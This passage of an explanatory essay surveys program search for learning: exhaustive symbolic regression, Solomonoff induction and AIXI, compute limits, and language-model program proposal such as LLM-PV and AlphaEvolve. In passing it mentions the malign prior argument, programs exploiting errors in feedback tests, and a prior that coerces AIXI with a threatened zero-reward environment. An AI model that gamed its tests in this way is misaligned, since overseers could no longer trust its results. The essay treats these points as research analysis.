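Astrophysicists have run this kind of search over formulas instead of programs. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) generated every formula in one variable that uses addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and inverses and has at most ten symbols, counting each operation, variable and adjustable number as one symbol. This gave 5.2 million formulas, of which 134,234 were different after simplification. Formulas contain no loops, so the search needs no time cap. But the adjustable numbers can take any value, and the computer fits them by gradual improvement from up to 30 random starting points, so the search is guaranteed to find the best formula only if this fitting succeeds.

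The score is the description length, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It has three parts. The first is the misfit, which is the information needed to correct the formula's predictions. The second is the information needed to write the formula itself. This is k ln n, where k is the number of symbols in the formula and n is the number of different symbols, plus a little for any whole numbers. The third is the information needed to specify the adjustable numbers, and each one adds more if it has to be specified more precisely.

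Bartlett and colleagues applied the search to the expansion of the universe. In the standard model of cosmology, the Friedmann equation gives the square of the expansion rate as a + bx³, where x is the factor by which expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. They used two datasets, one with 32 measurements based on the ages of stars in galaxies and the other with 1,590 supernovae.

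| Data | Formula | Misfit | Formula cost | Cost of numbers | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 galaxy measurements | ax² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 | 1 |
| 32 galaxy measurements | a + bx³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 | 39 |
| 1,590 supernovae | ax^x | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 | 1 |
| 1,590 supernovae | a + bx³ | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 | 37 |

The Friedmann equation fits both datasets better than the winning formulas do, but the penalty for its extra symbols outweighs the improvement. It wouldn't have won on fit alone either. Ranked that way, even a more flexible version, with an adjustable power in place of the cube, came only 829th on the galaxy data and 202nd on the supernovae. The five best-fitting formulas on each dataset had nine or ten symbols.

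Bartlett and colleagues ran the search on artificial galaxy measurements generated from the Friedmann equation itself. With the present uncertainty of about 20 percent per measurement, the search needed around 1,000 measurements to rank the true equation first. With an uncertainty of 5 percent, ten were enough. So 32 measurements would probably have led to a formula that was too simple even if the Friedmann equation were exactly right, and Bartlett and colleagues don't conclude that it is wrong. The formula ax^x does well because it is nearly equal to the Friedmann equation for nearby objects, where most of the data are, though the two diverge further away.

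When data are plentiful and free of noise, the method can find the true formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reports a test with 100,000 exact points from a bell curve. The exhaustive search found the curve in its simplest form, with seven symbols. Only one of five other programs, which don't try every formula, found it, and in a longer form.

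*A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) tested the scoring rule separately from the search. It took seven known formulas, generated 100 noisy data points from each, and hid each formula among altered versions chosen to overfit the data. Description length ranked the true formula 5th on average, and training error ranked it 62nd. But the paper also cites a comparison on 20 real datasets in which no rule was reliable. Rules favouring accuracy often overfitted, while those favouring simplicity chose formulas that were too crude.

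The dependence on language also appears in practice. Desmond describes a search for the formula behind cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion in the very early universe, with only three measured numbers as data. The search selected exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field thought to have driven inflation. He considers this formula unlikely to come from any sensible physical theory. When the penalty on a formula depended instead on its resemblance to published formulas, the search selected a(b + (log φ)²) with one set of operations and aφ^(b/φ) with another.

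*The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (Ford, Desmond and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to describe how many galaxies there are of each brightness and mass. For one set of brightness data, the top-ranked formula predicts a slightly negative number of galaxies at very high brightness, and the total light it implies diverges. The researchers had to check separately for such behaviour outside the range of the data. For galaxy masses, the search stopped at ten symbols, and a formula with 23 symbols had a description length about 200 nats lower than anything the search found, although the fitted version falls below zero for very small galaxies.

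## Averaging over all programs: Solomonoff induction

When several programs fit the data, a search returns only one, so its user doesn't see what the others predict. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using all of them. His predictor discards every program that contradicts the data and averages the predictions of the rest, with weights that halve for each extra bit of program length.

The small language with instructions A, S, D and J shows the difference. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and output 4, and we want to predict the output for input 3. Sixteen of the 340 programs turn 1 into 4. A 4-bit program gets a weight of 16/256, a 6-bit program 4/256 and an 8-bit program 1/256.

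| Answer for input 3 | Programs that give it | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | AD, DAA and five 8-bit programs | 25/256 | 48.1% |
| 12 | DD and six 8-bit programs | 22/256 | 42.3% |
| 6 | AAA | 4/256 | 7.7% |
| 20 | DSDD | 1/256 | 1.9% |

A search for the shortest program finds a tie between AD and DD and returns whichever it tried first, so it answers either 8 or 12 without indicating any uncertainty. The average gives 8 only slightly more weight than 12, which reflects how little one example can settle. A second example, in which 3 gives 8, would leave only the seven programs in the first row.

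### Weights and updates

Solomonoff's version uses a universal programming language and doesn't limit program length. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence. This covers most other tasks, because we can write their questions and answers as one sequence of bits.

Imagine a universal machine that reads its program from one tape, bit by bit, and writes its output on another tape without ever erasing anything. Someone fills the program tape by tossing a coin. The probability that the output begins with the string x is M(x). Any particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L), so

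M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program p ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes writing x, so no program counts twice. The next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 20. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−20), a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If the 10-bit program outputs 1 next and the 20-bit program outputs 0, the predictor gives 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 percent. If the next bit is 0, the 10-bit program no longer fits the data, and the 20-bit program has all the weight.

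The same rule handles random data, because some programs copy the rest of the program tape to the output. Suppose the 10-bit program does this and the 20-bit program writes 1s forever. The copying program needs one more bit of tape to match each bit of data, so its weight halves with each bit. After ten 1s in a row, the two programs have equal weights. After twenty, the program that writes only 1s has 1,024 times the weight of the copying program.

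### How much the average can lose

Log loss is a standard way to score a predictor. If the predictor gave probability q to the bit that came next, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The loss is 1 bit when q is 1/2, and just over 10 bits for the mistake in the first example, where q was 1/1,025.

If we group programs by their opening instructions, M becomes a weighted average of predictors. Take any one of them, with weight w, and let P(x) be the probability it gives to the whole sequence x. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in a few lines that the average can't do much worse:

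1. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × P(x).
2. Therefore M(x) ≥ w × P(x).
3. Taking logarithms, log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the total loss of the average, and log₂(1/P(x)) is the total loss of the chosen predictor. If the predictor takes L bits to specify, its weight is 2^(−L), so the average's total loss is at most L bits more than the predictor's. This is true for every sequence, wherever it comes from.

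For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program writes the sequence exactly. The program loses nothing, so the average loses at most 1,000 bits in total, even if the sequence never ends. The average loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. In a sequence of a million bits, that is at most one bit in a thousand.

A second bound applies when a probability rule generates the data, such as a biased coin or something more complicated, and a program of K bits can calculate the probabilities. The expected extra loss of the average, compared with the true rule, is at most K bits, or K ln 2 nats. At each step, the expected extra loss in nats is at least twice the square of the gap between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability. Adding up all the steps gives

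total expected squared error ≤ K ln 2 / 2

which is the form that Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, uses. For K = 1,000 the limit is about 347, over an endless sequence. The prediction can therefore be off by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times on average.

Özkural concludes that the error falls very rapidly. But the bound limits the total error without saying when the errors occur, and a few could come very late. (The malign prior argument, the claim that some short programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants shape the output, depends on errors at well-chosen moments.)

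### Keeping one program or keeping them all

Exhaustive search keeps only one program and has a length cap and a time cap, while Solomonoff induction has neither cap. We could turn exhaustive search into Solomonoff induction by averaging the programs that fit the data, with the weights above, and raising both caps without limit.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, studied a predictor that uses only one model at each step, chosen by the minimum description length principle as the one with the shortest total description, instead of averaging over all models. They prove that its predictions also converge to the true probabilities if the true rule is among the candidates, but the guarantee is far weaker. They count the error on both possible symbols, which doubles all the totals. For K = 1,000, the limit on the total error is 693 for the average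 and 21 × 2^1,000, or about 2 × 10^302, for the single model.

One of their examples shows this gap. Suppose there are 1,024 models with equal weights. One writes 1s forever, and each of the others writes a different number of 1s, from 0 to 1,022, and then 0s forever. The true sequence is all 1s. A search that goes through the models in order of their number of 1s, and uses the first that fits the sequence so far, starts with the model that writes only 0s. That model is wrong at the first step, the model with a single 1 is wrong at the second, and so on, so the search makes 1,023 mistakes in a row.

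The average starts by giving the next 1 a probability of 1,023/1,024, because only one of the models predicts a 0. One wrong model drops out at every step, and the average's total squared error over the whole sequence is about 1.3. Poland and Hutter also analyse a more careful method, which compares the best description of the data followed by a 0 with the best description of the data followed by a 1. In this example the two descriptions are equally good until the last wrong model drops out, so the method gives 0 and 1 equal probability for 1,023 steps, and its total squared error is 511.5.

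The example depends on a sequence whose future can suddenly stop resembling its past. With independent examples, such as the images in MNIST, the Occam bound gives a single short program a good guarantee. Poland and Hutter also find that for independent data, under a mild condition on the weights, the single model's error falls steadily even when its total error is large, and they consider this tolerable in practice. So keeping only one program is much riskier when predicting a sequence that can change than when labelling photographs.

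It also takes less computation, because you only have to find and run one model. Özkural reports another disagreement, about what Occam's razor means. David Dowe takes it to mean choosing the single simplest theory among those that fit equally well, while Solomonoff considered it an advantage to keep a variety of theories.

### Why no computer can run it

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−L) whenever an L-bit program finishes writing x. The estimate never decreases, and it approaches the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as the computation continues.

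Suppose that after a year of computing, the only program found that writes the data is 20 bits long and continues with 0. The estimated probability of a 0 is then 100 percent. If a slow 10-bit program later finishes writing the same data and continues with 1, the estimate drops to 0.1 percent. There could always be another slow, short program still running. Successive estimates do converge to the right prediction, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can calculate the prediction to a known accuracy.

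Programs that write a few bits and then run forever without writing any more cause another difficulty. They contribute to M(x) but predict neither 0 nor 1 as the next bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum fixes this. Another option is to leave these programs out of M, but Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the result is even harder to calculate, because successive estimates no longer converge to it.

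The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more general argument in 1963, directed at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor assigns a probability above 1/2 to the first bit being 1, we make that bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. We choose every later bit by the same rule, each time giving the predictor the sequence so far. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. Yet the sequence is easy to specify, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and applying this rule.

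So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Since Solomonoff's predictor can, it isn't computable. Even the magic laptop can't run it, because the laptop only runs programs. A machine that could solve the halting problem could run Solomonoff's predictor, but Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument would then apply again, to the sequences that machine could produce.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) uses this argument to show that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, a program made of the predictor and a few extra instructions can generate a sequence that the predictor can't learn. This sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so if the predictor's complexity were well below n, the sequence would be among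 those it can learn, which is a contradiction.

A predictor of about this size exists. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that write output forever. The predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have written one more bit than the data contain. It then picks one whose output agrees with the data and predicts the next bit that program wrote. Once the data are long enough, only the h endless programs write enough bits, and the data rule out every wrong one. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

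This is an exhaustive search in which the number h replaces the time cap. No program can calculate h for every n, and h accounts for almost all of the predictor's complexity. Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. But no simple predictor can learn all the sequences up to a high complexity.

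The theorem applies to a search with ordinary caps too. Suppose that, after each bit, the search looks for the shortest program that writes the data so far within Y steps per bit, and uses it to predict the next bit. The search is a short program, even for enormous X and Y, as long as these numbers have short descriptions, so another short program can defeat it. If X is large, this other program is well within the length cap X. But it has to run the whole search to compute which bit to avoid, which takes about Y × 2^X steps, so the time cap Y excludes it. Raising Y enough would include this program, but another short program would defeat the new search.

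### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Li and Vitányi write in their standard textbook that Solomonoff's theory "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Özkural regards the universal prior as a complete formalization of Occam's razor and thinks that Solomonoff in effect supplied the axioms of artificial intelligence. Poland and Hutter are more cautious. They say that universal prediction takes a great deal of computation but is valuable because it explores the limits of what computers can learn. They also consider its main assumption very weak, since it only requires that some program could calculate the probabilities behind the data.

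Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but doubts that they support a preference for simplicity. The proof of the regret bound works for any positive weight w. Even if one bizarre 1,000-bit program got half of the total weight and the short programs got very little, the average would still eventually learn every computable sequence. The predictor succeeds because it gives every candidate some weight, whether or not shorter programs get more.

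A related theorem makes the problem worse. For any computable way of assigning the weights, there is a universal machine whose random programs produce the same predictor. On that machine, the bizarre program is short. Calling a program simple may then only mean that it has a large weight. The invariance theorem helps little, because the translator between two machines can be arbitrarily long. For any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are even sequences on which their predictions never converge.

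One reply is that only a few programs can have large weights, because the weights add up to at most 1. At most 1,000 programs can have a weight above 1/1,000, so almost all long programs must have tiny weights in any language. This is true, but it doesn't determine which programs should get the largest weights. Another reply is that people care about errors made in a finite time, and the bounds on those errors depend on the weights. The total loss is at most 1,000 bits for a source with a 1,000-bit program, but could be as high as 11,000 bits for one with an 11,000-bit program.

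The second reply helps only if the data sources we encounter have short programs in the language we chose. That is an assumption about the world, like the one needed to avoid the conclusion of the no-free-lunch theorems.

Solomonoff also suggested that his predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems. Nobody can reach it, but researchers could get closer by raising limits on program length and running time, and some have described neural networks as approximations of it. Sterkenburg has three objections:

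- For any computable method, someone can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation. Describing a method in this way therefore says nothing specific about it.
- Every computable approximation fails on some computable sequences, by Putnam's argument. It loses the property that made the original an ideal.
- The theory doesn't say which universal machine to approximate, or which approximation does better on a limited amount of data.

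He concludes that the advice amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers should instead work out which assumptions their methods make and when those assumptions are appropriate. So someone planning an exhaustive search needs to justify the choice of programming language based on the task, because Solomonoff's theorems don't justify it.

### Estimates from small machines

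If different natural programming languages gave similar weights, the choice of language would matter less in practice. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by running very large numbers of small programs and counting how often each output appears.

In the small language, the number of programs that produce an output is a clue to the length of its shortest program. Given the input 1, sixteen of the 340 programs output 4, and the shortest of them has two instructions. Only ADDD and DDDD output 16, and both have four instructions. An output with a short program usually has many longer ones too, because we can add instructions that cancel out. Levin proved more generally that if random programs that stop produce a string with probability 2^(−k), the string's Kolmogorov complexity is k bits, up to a constant that depends on the language.

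*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) applies this to Turing machines with five states and two symbols. It approximates how often these machines produce each string and converts the frequencies into estimates of complexity. The method works for short strings, for which ordinary compression programs are of little use. The fifth Busy Beaver value was unknown in 2012, so the researchers had to estimate how many steps to run a machine before treating it as one that never stops. Nearly all five-state machines that stop do so early, so setting the limit too low probably changed few of the frequencies. The researchers also compared the results with those for a smaller set of machines and report that the estimates depend little on the set's size.

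An earlier paper, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), compared small Turing machines with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Four-bit strings appeared with similar frequencies in the two systems. In both, a string and its reversal also had similar frequencies, which is unsurprising for Turing machines because every machine has a mirror image that moves left where the original moves right.

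These results suggest that some simple, commonly used languages agree about which short strings are simple. They don't remove Sterkenburg's objection, because the constant in Levin's theorem can easily be larger than the complexity of a short string, and agreement about strings of a few bits is only weak evidence of agreement about programs of 1,000 bits.

### AIXI, the version that acts

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its candidate programs is a possible environment, which takes the actions so far as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs by the universal prior, updates the weights after each step, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, discounting distant rewards.

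For prediction, the choice of universal machine costs at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for AIXI no such guarantee exists. Their main construction takes any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and makes AIXI follow it:

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted average of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
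2. Choose a small number ε. Build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary average a weight of ε/2.
3. While the agent follows the policy, the two parts make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the threatening environment keeps 99 percent of the weight.
4. Deviating earns nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the ordinary average, so its expected value is at most 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the policy's expected value is above 0.01, AIXI follows the policy.

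The new prior corresponds to a universal machine and predicts almost as well as the old one. It contains the old prior with a weight of 0.005, so by the regret bound its loss is at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, higher. The same change can keep AIXI doing nothing for as long as doing nothing earns a small reward, because an agent only observes the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted.

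Leike and Hutter apply this to a task where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, well above the threshold. With the corresponding prior, AIXI follows this policy and does worse than random guessing. But AIXI succeeds at this task if it considers only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then has no effect. In another construction, every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

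Both constructions use contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one by considering how easily universal machines simulate each other, and proved that this approach doesn't single out any weighting of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to collections of environments that don't include the weighted average itself, so the problem doesn't come only from the enormous range of environments that AIXI considers.

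An agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best possible from the situation it is in, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But that situation may be a trap, where even the best policy gets very little reward. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own calculations, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

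## What the search would cost, and what is done instead

An exhaustive search takes about Y × 2^X steps per training example, so the available computation limits program length. The largest estimates published in 2025 for training a single AI model were about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). If each operation performs one step, that is enough to run every 88-bit (11-byte) program for one step. At a million steps per program, the limit drops to 68 bits. Newer models may well have used more, but ten times as much computation raises the limit by only 3.3 bits.

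These figures assume a single training example. Running every program on all 60,000 MNIST images would lower the limit to 52 bits, which is less than a six-state Turing machine needs. A search for a perfect fit can avoid most of this extra computation by dropping each program at its first mistake. A program that guesses digits at random would be dropped after about 1.1 images on average.

### The physical limits

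Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done since the Big Bang. He starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics, which limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The energy of the matter we could have observed is roughly its density ρ times c² (c is the speed of light), multiplied by a volume of about c³t³, where t is the age of the universe. Dividing this energy by ħ and multiplying by t gives

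operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

With a density of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, the result is about 10^120. Lloyd ignores factors such as 2 and π, which hardly affect the program length.

Schmidhuber considers a smaller machine, a computer with the mass of the sun. Physics allows about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of computer, so this one could perform about 10^83 in a minute. He calculates that in that time it might find a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but not a 300-bit one. By the same arithmetic, finding the 300-bit program would take about 3 × 10^21 years.

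| Budget | Operations | Longest programs at one step each | At a million steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 88 bits | 68 bits |
| All computers up to about 2001 (Lloyd's deliberately high estimate) | 2 × 10^31 | 103 bits | 84 bits |
| A sun-sized computer for one minute | 1.2 × 10^83 | 275 bits | 256 bits |
| The whole universe so far | 10^120 | 398 bits | 378 bits |

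The last three rows count elementary bit operations. An arithmetic operation takes many of these, so the rows overestimate how much could be searched. Even so, the whole universe could only have searched programs of up to about 50 bytes.

### How long a program that learns has to be

A program that trains a neural network can be surprisingly short. This line of Python-like code is one:

```
for x,y in D:h=tanh(A@x);e=(y-B@h)/99;A+=outer(B*e*(1-h*h),x);B+=e*h
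```

D contains the training examples, each with an input x and a right answer y. A and B hold the weights of a two-layer network and start with random values. The program calculates the middle layer h, then the error e (scaled down to keep the changes small), and adjusts both sets of weights by gradient descent.

The line has 68 characters, or 544 bits at 8 bits per character. If we instead count each name, number or operator as one symbol, it has 52 symbols. Singhal and colleagues assume 64 kinds of symbol when they measure Python programs this way, so each symbol takes 6 bits and the whole line takes 312. The universe could have run every program of this length for a million steps, but the sun-sized computer could not do so in a minute. The search would take about 10^73 times as many operations as a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

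This length depends on the language, which here already includes instructions for multiplying tables of numbers. Schmidhuber's experiment with the Towers of Hanoi shows how much the choice of language can matter. The puzzle-specific part of the solution had seven instructions, chosen from a language of 73, so a random guess would produce it about once in 10^13 attempts. If the language had contained only those seven instructions, the chance would have been about one in 800,000. But to build that language, he would have needed to know which instructions the solution used.

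Programs that learn are much shorter than most programs that learning produces. Modern networks can take up close to a terabyte, while the source code that trains them may take only kilobytes. A search for a learning algorithm therefore has far fewer candidates than a search through all possible settings of a network's weights, but still too many to try one by one.

### What would change if P equalled NP

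The figure of 2^X comes from trying the candidates one by one, and nobody has proved that this is necessary. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but this is unproven.

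Deciding whether some circuit with at most 1,000 gates fits a given set of examples is a problem in NP, because a proposed circuit can be checked quickly. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations without loops, so checking it only requires running it on each example. The problem is also in NP for programs if the time cap is low enough to make checking quick.

If P equalled NP, we could find a program that fits by asking about one bit at a time:

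1. Ask whether any program of at most 1,000 bits that begins with 0 fits the data. If so, make the first bit 0, and otherwise try 1.
2. Ask the same question about programs that begin with that bit followed by a 0.
3. Continue until the program is complete.

This takes about 1,000 questions instead of 2^1,000 trials. Repeating the procedure with different length limits would find the shortest program that fits, and similar questions would find the program that makes the fewest mistakes.

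Whether this would be practical depends on the power. The MNIST images contain about 3.8 × 10^8 bits. If the number of steps needed to answer a question were the cube of that, it would be about 5 × 10^25, which a large training run could perform. If it were the tenth power, it would be about 6 × 10^85, too many for the sun-sized computer to finish in a minute. A proof that P equals NP might also not provide a usable method.

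Cryptography provides evidence against such a shortcut, because it relies on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse and could not exist if P equalled NP. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can always learn as well as the best neural network of moderate size. Practical methods therefore have to give up the guarantee or aim to match something weaker than the best network.

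### Where gradient descent gets stuck

Gradient descent, unlike an exhaustive search, doesn't guarantee finding the best network. The computation it needs depends on how many adjustments it makes, not on how many networks are possible. It works when a partly right network scores better than a wrong one, because the score can then be used to choose the next adjustment.

Parity tasks have no such indications. Suppose each input has 100 random bits, and the label records whether an odd number of ten particular bits are 1. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten. A guess with nine correct bits and one wrong one predicts the right label exactly half the time, no better than a guess with all ten wrong.

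Yet a short, fast algorithm can do the task. Each example gives an equation about which bits matter, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method, solves these equations. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough.

Singhal and colleagues study a simplified form of gradient descent in which each example contributes only a b-bit number. They prove that, with N possible parity rules, the method needs at least on the order of √N/2^b examples to get the error below 25 percent. In this case √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, the minimum is around 16,000 examples with 8-bit numbers, but with 32-bit numbers it falls below one example and is uninformative.

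Their experiment is more informative. They trained a network with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of this task. The network labelled all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new ones was close to chance.

### A network that can match any short learning algorithm

Goel and colleagues asked whether a neural network could discover an algorithm like Gaussian elimination by itself. They defined a standard called Turing-optimality, which compares a learner with other learning algorithms instead of with every possible classifier.

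The competitors are Turing machines with at most s states. Each receives m labelled examples of d bits, runs for at most (2dm)^k steps, and outputs a classifier. The learner receives those examples and some additional ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier's error must be at most ε above the best competitor's. A Turing-optimal learner does this for any fixed s and k, and its running time and number of additional examples grow only polynomially with d, m, 1/ε and 1/δ.

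Exhaustive search can meet this definition. It tries every Turing machine with s states as a learning algorithm and keeps the one whose classifier does best on held-back examples. The number of machines grows exponentially with s, so the search takes polynomial time only because the definition treats s as a constant.

Goel and colleagues prove that a fairly simple neural network can also meet it:

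- The first layer stores the training set. Gradient descent goes through the examples once, and each update writes one example into one row of weights.
- The rest of the network applies the same small filter across its whole width, again and again. A Turing machine only changes its tape near its current position, so one application of a suitable filter can simulate one step of the machine. The network repeats this until the machine has finished learning and classified the new input.
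- Nothing trains the filter. The procedure picks its weights at random, tests the resulting network on held-back examples, and starts again with new random weights. After enough attempts, it keeps the best network.

Gradient descent therefore only stores data, and the search for an algorithm is random guessing. For a ten-state machine, the filter in the proof has about three million weights. Even if each had only two possible values, the guaranteed chance of guessing them all correctly would be less than 1 in 10^900,000. There are only about 2 × 10^32 ten-state machines of the Busy Beaver kind, so listing them all would take far less computation.

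The construction isn't meant to be efficient, and Goel and colleagues say that its constants are much too large for practice. Other filters might work as well as the one in the proof. The theorem shows that a network with a small, repeated set of weights can run any short learning algorithm, but it gives no fast way to find the right weights. Goel and colleagues suggest that some exhaustive search may be unavoidable for algorithmic problems. They also warn that programs found by enumeration would be hard to interpret, and risky to use if they didn't do what people expected.

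### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search starts with a population of programs, makes random changes to the better ones and discards others. It tests far fewer programs than exhaustive search, but it makes progress only if some of the changes improve the score.

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used this method in AutoML-Zero to search for learning algorithms. Each candidate program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the right answer. The programs started empty and could use only basic mathematical operations. The system rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then added refinements that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time.

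The researchers made the search easier by dividing the programs into those three parts. They also scored candidates on many small tasks, so that a program would do badly if it had only memorised one set of answers.

### Letting a language model propose the programs

Random changes ignore what programmers know about useful code. A large language model, trained on a great deal of human writing and software, can suggest programs that are much more likely to work. Singhal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, which they call LLM-PV:

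1. They give the language model GPT-5 100 labelled examples and ask for a Python program that explains them.
2. They collect up to five programs this way and discard any that fail to run.
3. They test the rest on another 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest mistakes.

The model never receives its programs' results on the second set, so these examples remain a fair test. The researchers then measured the chosen program's accuracy on 10,000 new examples. In the following tasks, the inputs are 100 digits or bits long, or of comparable size, and guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

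| Task | LLM-PV | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten unknown bits | 100% | 54.0% |
| Whether a string is a palindrome | 100% | 87.1% |
| Whether a number is prime | 100% | 61.8% |
| Whether a number plus 47 is prime | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Parity based on the hash function SHA-256 | 50.1% | 54.0% |

The other methods included networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned language models, and larger language models that predicted labels directly from the examples. LLM-PV got 100 percent on ten of the 13 tasks.

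In one run on prime numbers, the model first tried rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then moved on to remainders after division, and finally wrote a Miller–Rabin test, a well-known algorithm for recognising primes. An exhaustive search would have had to try about 10^21 strings just to cover every ten-character program.

The number of proposals needed depends on p, the chance that a proposed program is good enough. If p is small, about ln(2/δ)/p proposals are enough to find one with probability at least 1 − δ/2. With only five proposals and δ = 0.05, p has to be at least about 52 percent. So LLM-PV's success means the model already had a high chance of proposing the right kind of program.

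This explains the failure on SHA-256, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know how they were produced. A computer generated the labels, so some program reproduces them, and an exhaustive search with high enough caps would find one that fits. But nothing in the examples would lead the language model to propose it.

The successes mostly involve rules that programmers already know, such as tests for primes and palindromes. To test the method on less recognisable data, Singhal and colleagues took five ordinary tabular datasets, such as one for predicting income, and disguised the numbers by rescaling and shifting them. LLM-PV was the most accurate on only one, with 72.2 percent against 70.8 for the runner-up. On the other four, it was between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points behind the best method.

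The theoretical guarantee is also weak at this scale. With five proposals, 100 test examples and δ = 0.05, it allows the chosen program's error to be almost 35 percentage points above the target. The high accuracy on 10,000 new examples is much stronger evidence.

LLM-PV makes a handful of independent guesses, while other systems use the results of each test to improve the next proposal. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, combines language models with evolutionary search. The models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the better ones become examples for further suggestions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, based on an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969, used 49.

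Feedback lets a system improve over many rounds, but it also turns the test examples into training data, as repeated tests do in Levin search. This matters when the test is only a sample of the cases people care about, or contains errors that a program can exploit. It isn't a problem for multiplication, because a mathematical check can show that the method always works. The Gemini system that found rules for 11 six-state Turing machines in 2026 reduces the risk by requiring a formal proof of each rule.

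The search is short in all of these systems because much of the work of finding good programs happened beforehand. Over decades, people wrote the code that the language model was given, and training the model took a very large amount of computing.

### Whether deep learning approximates ideal induction

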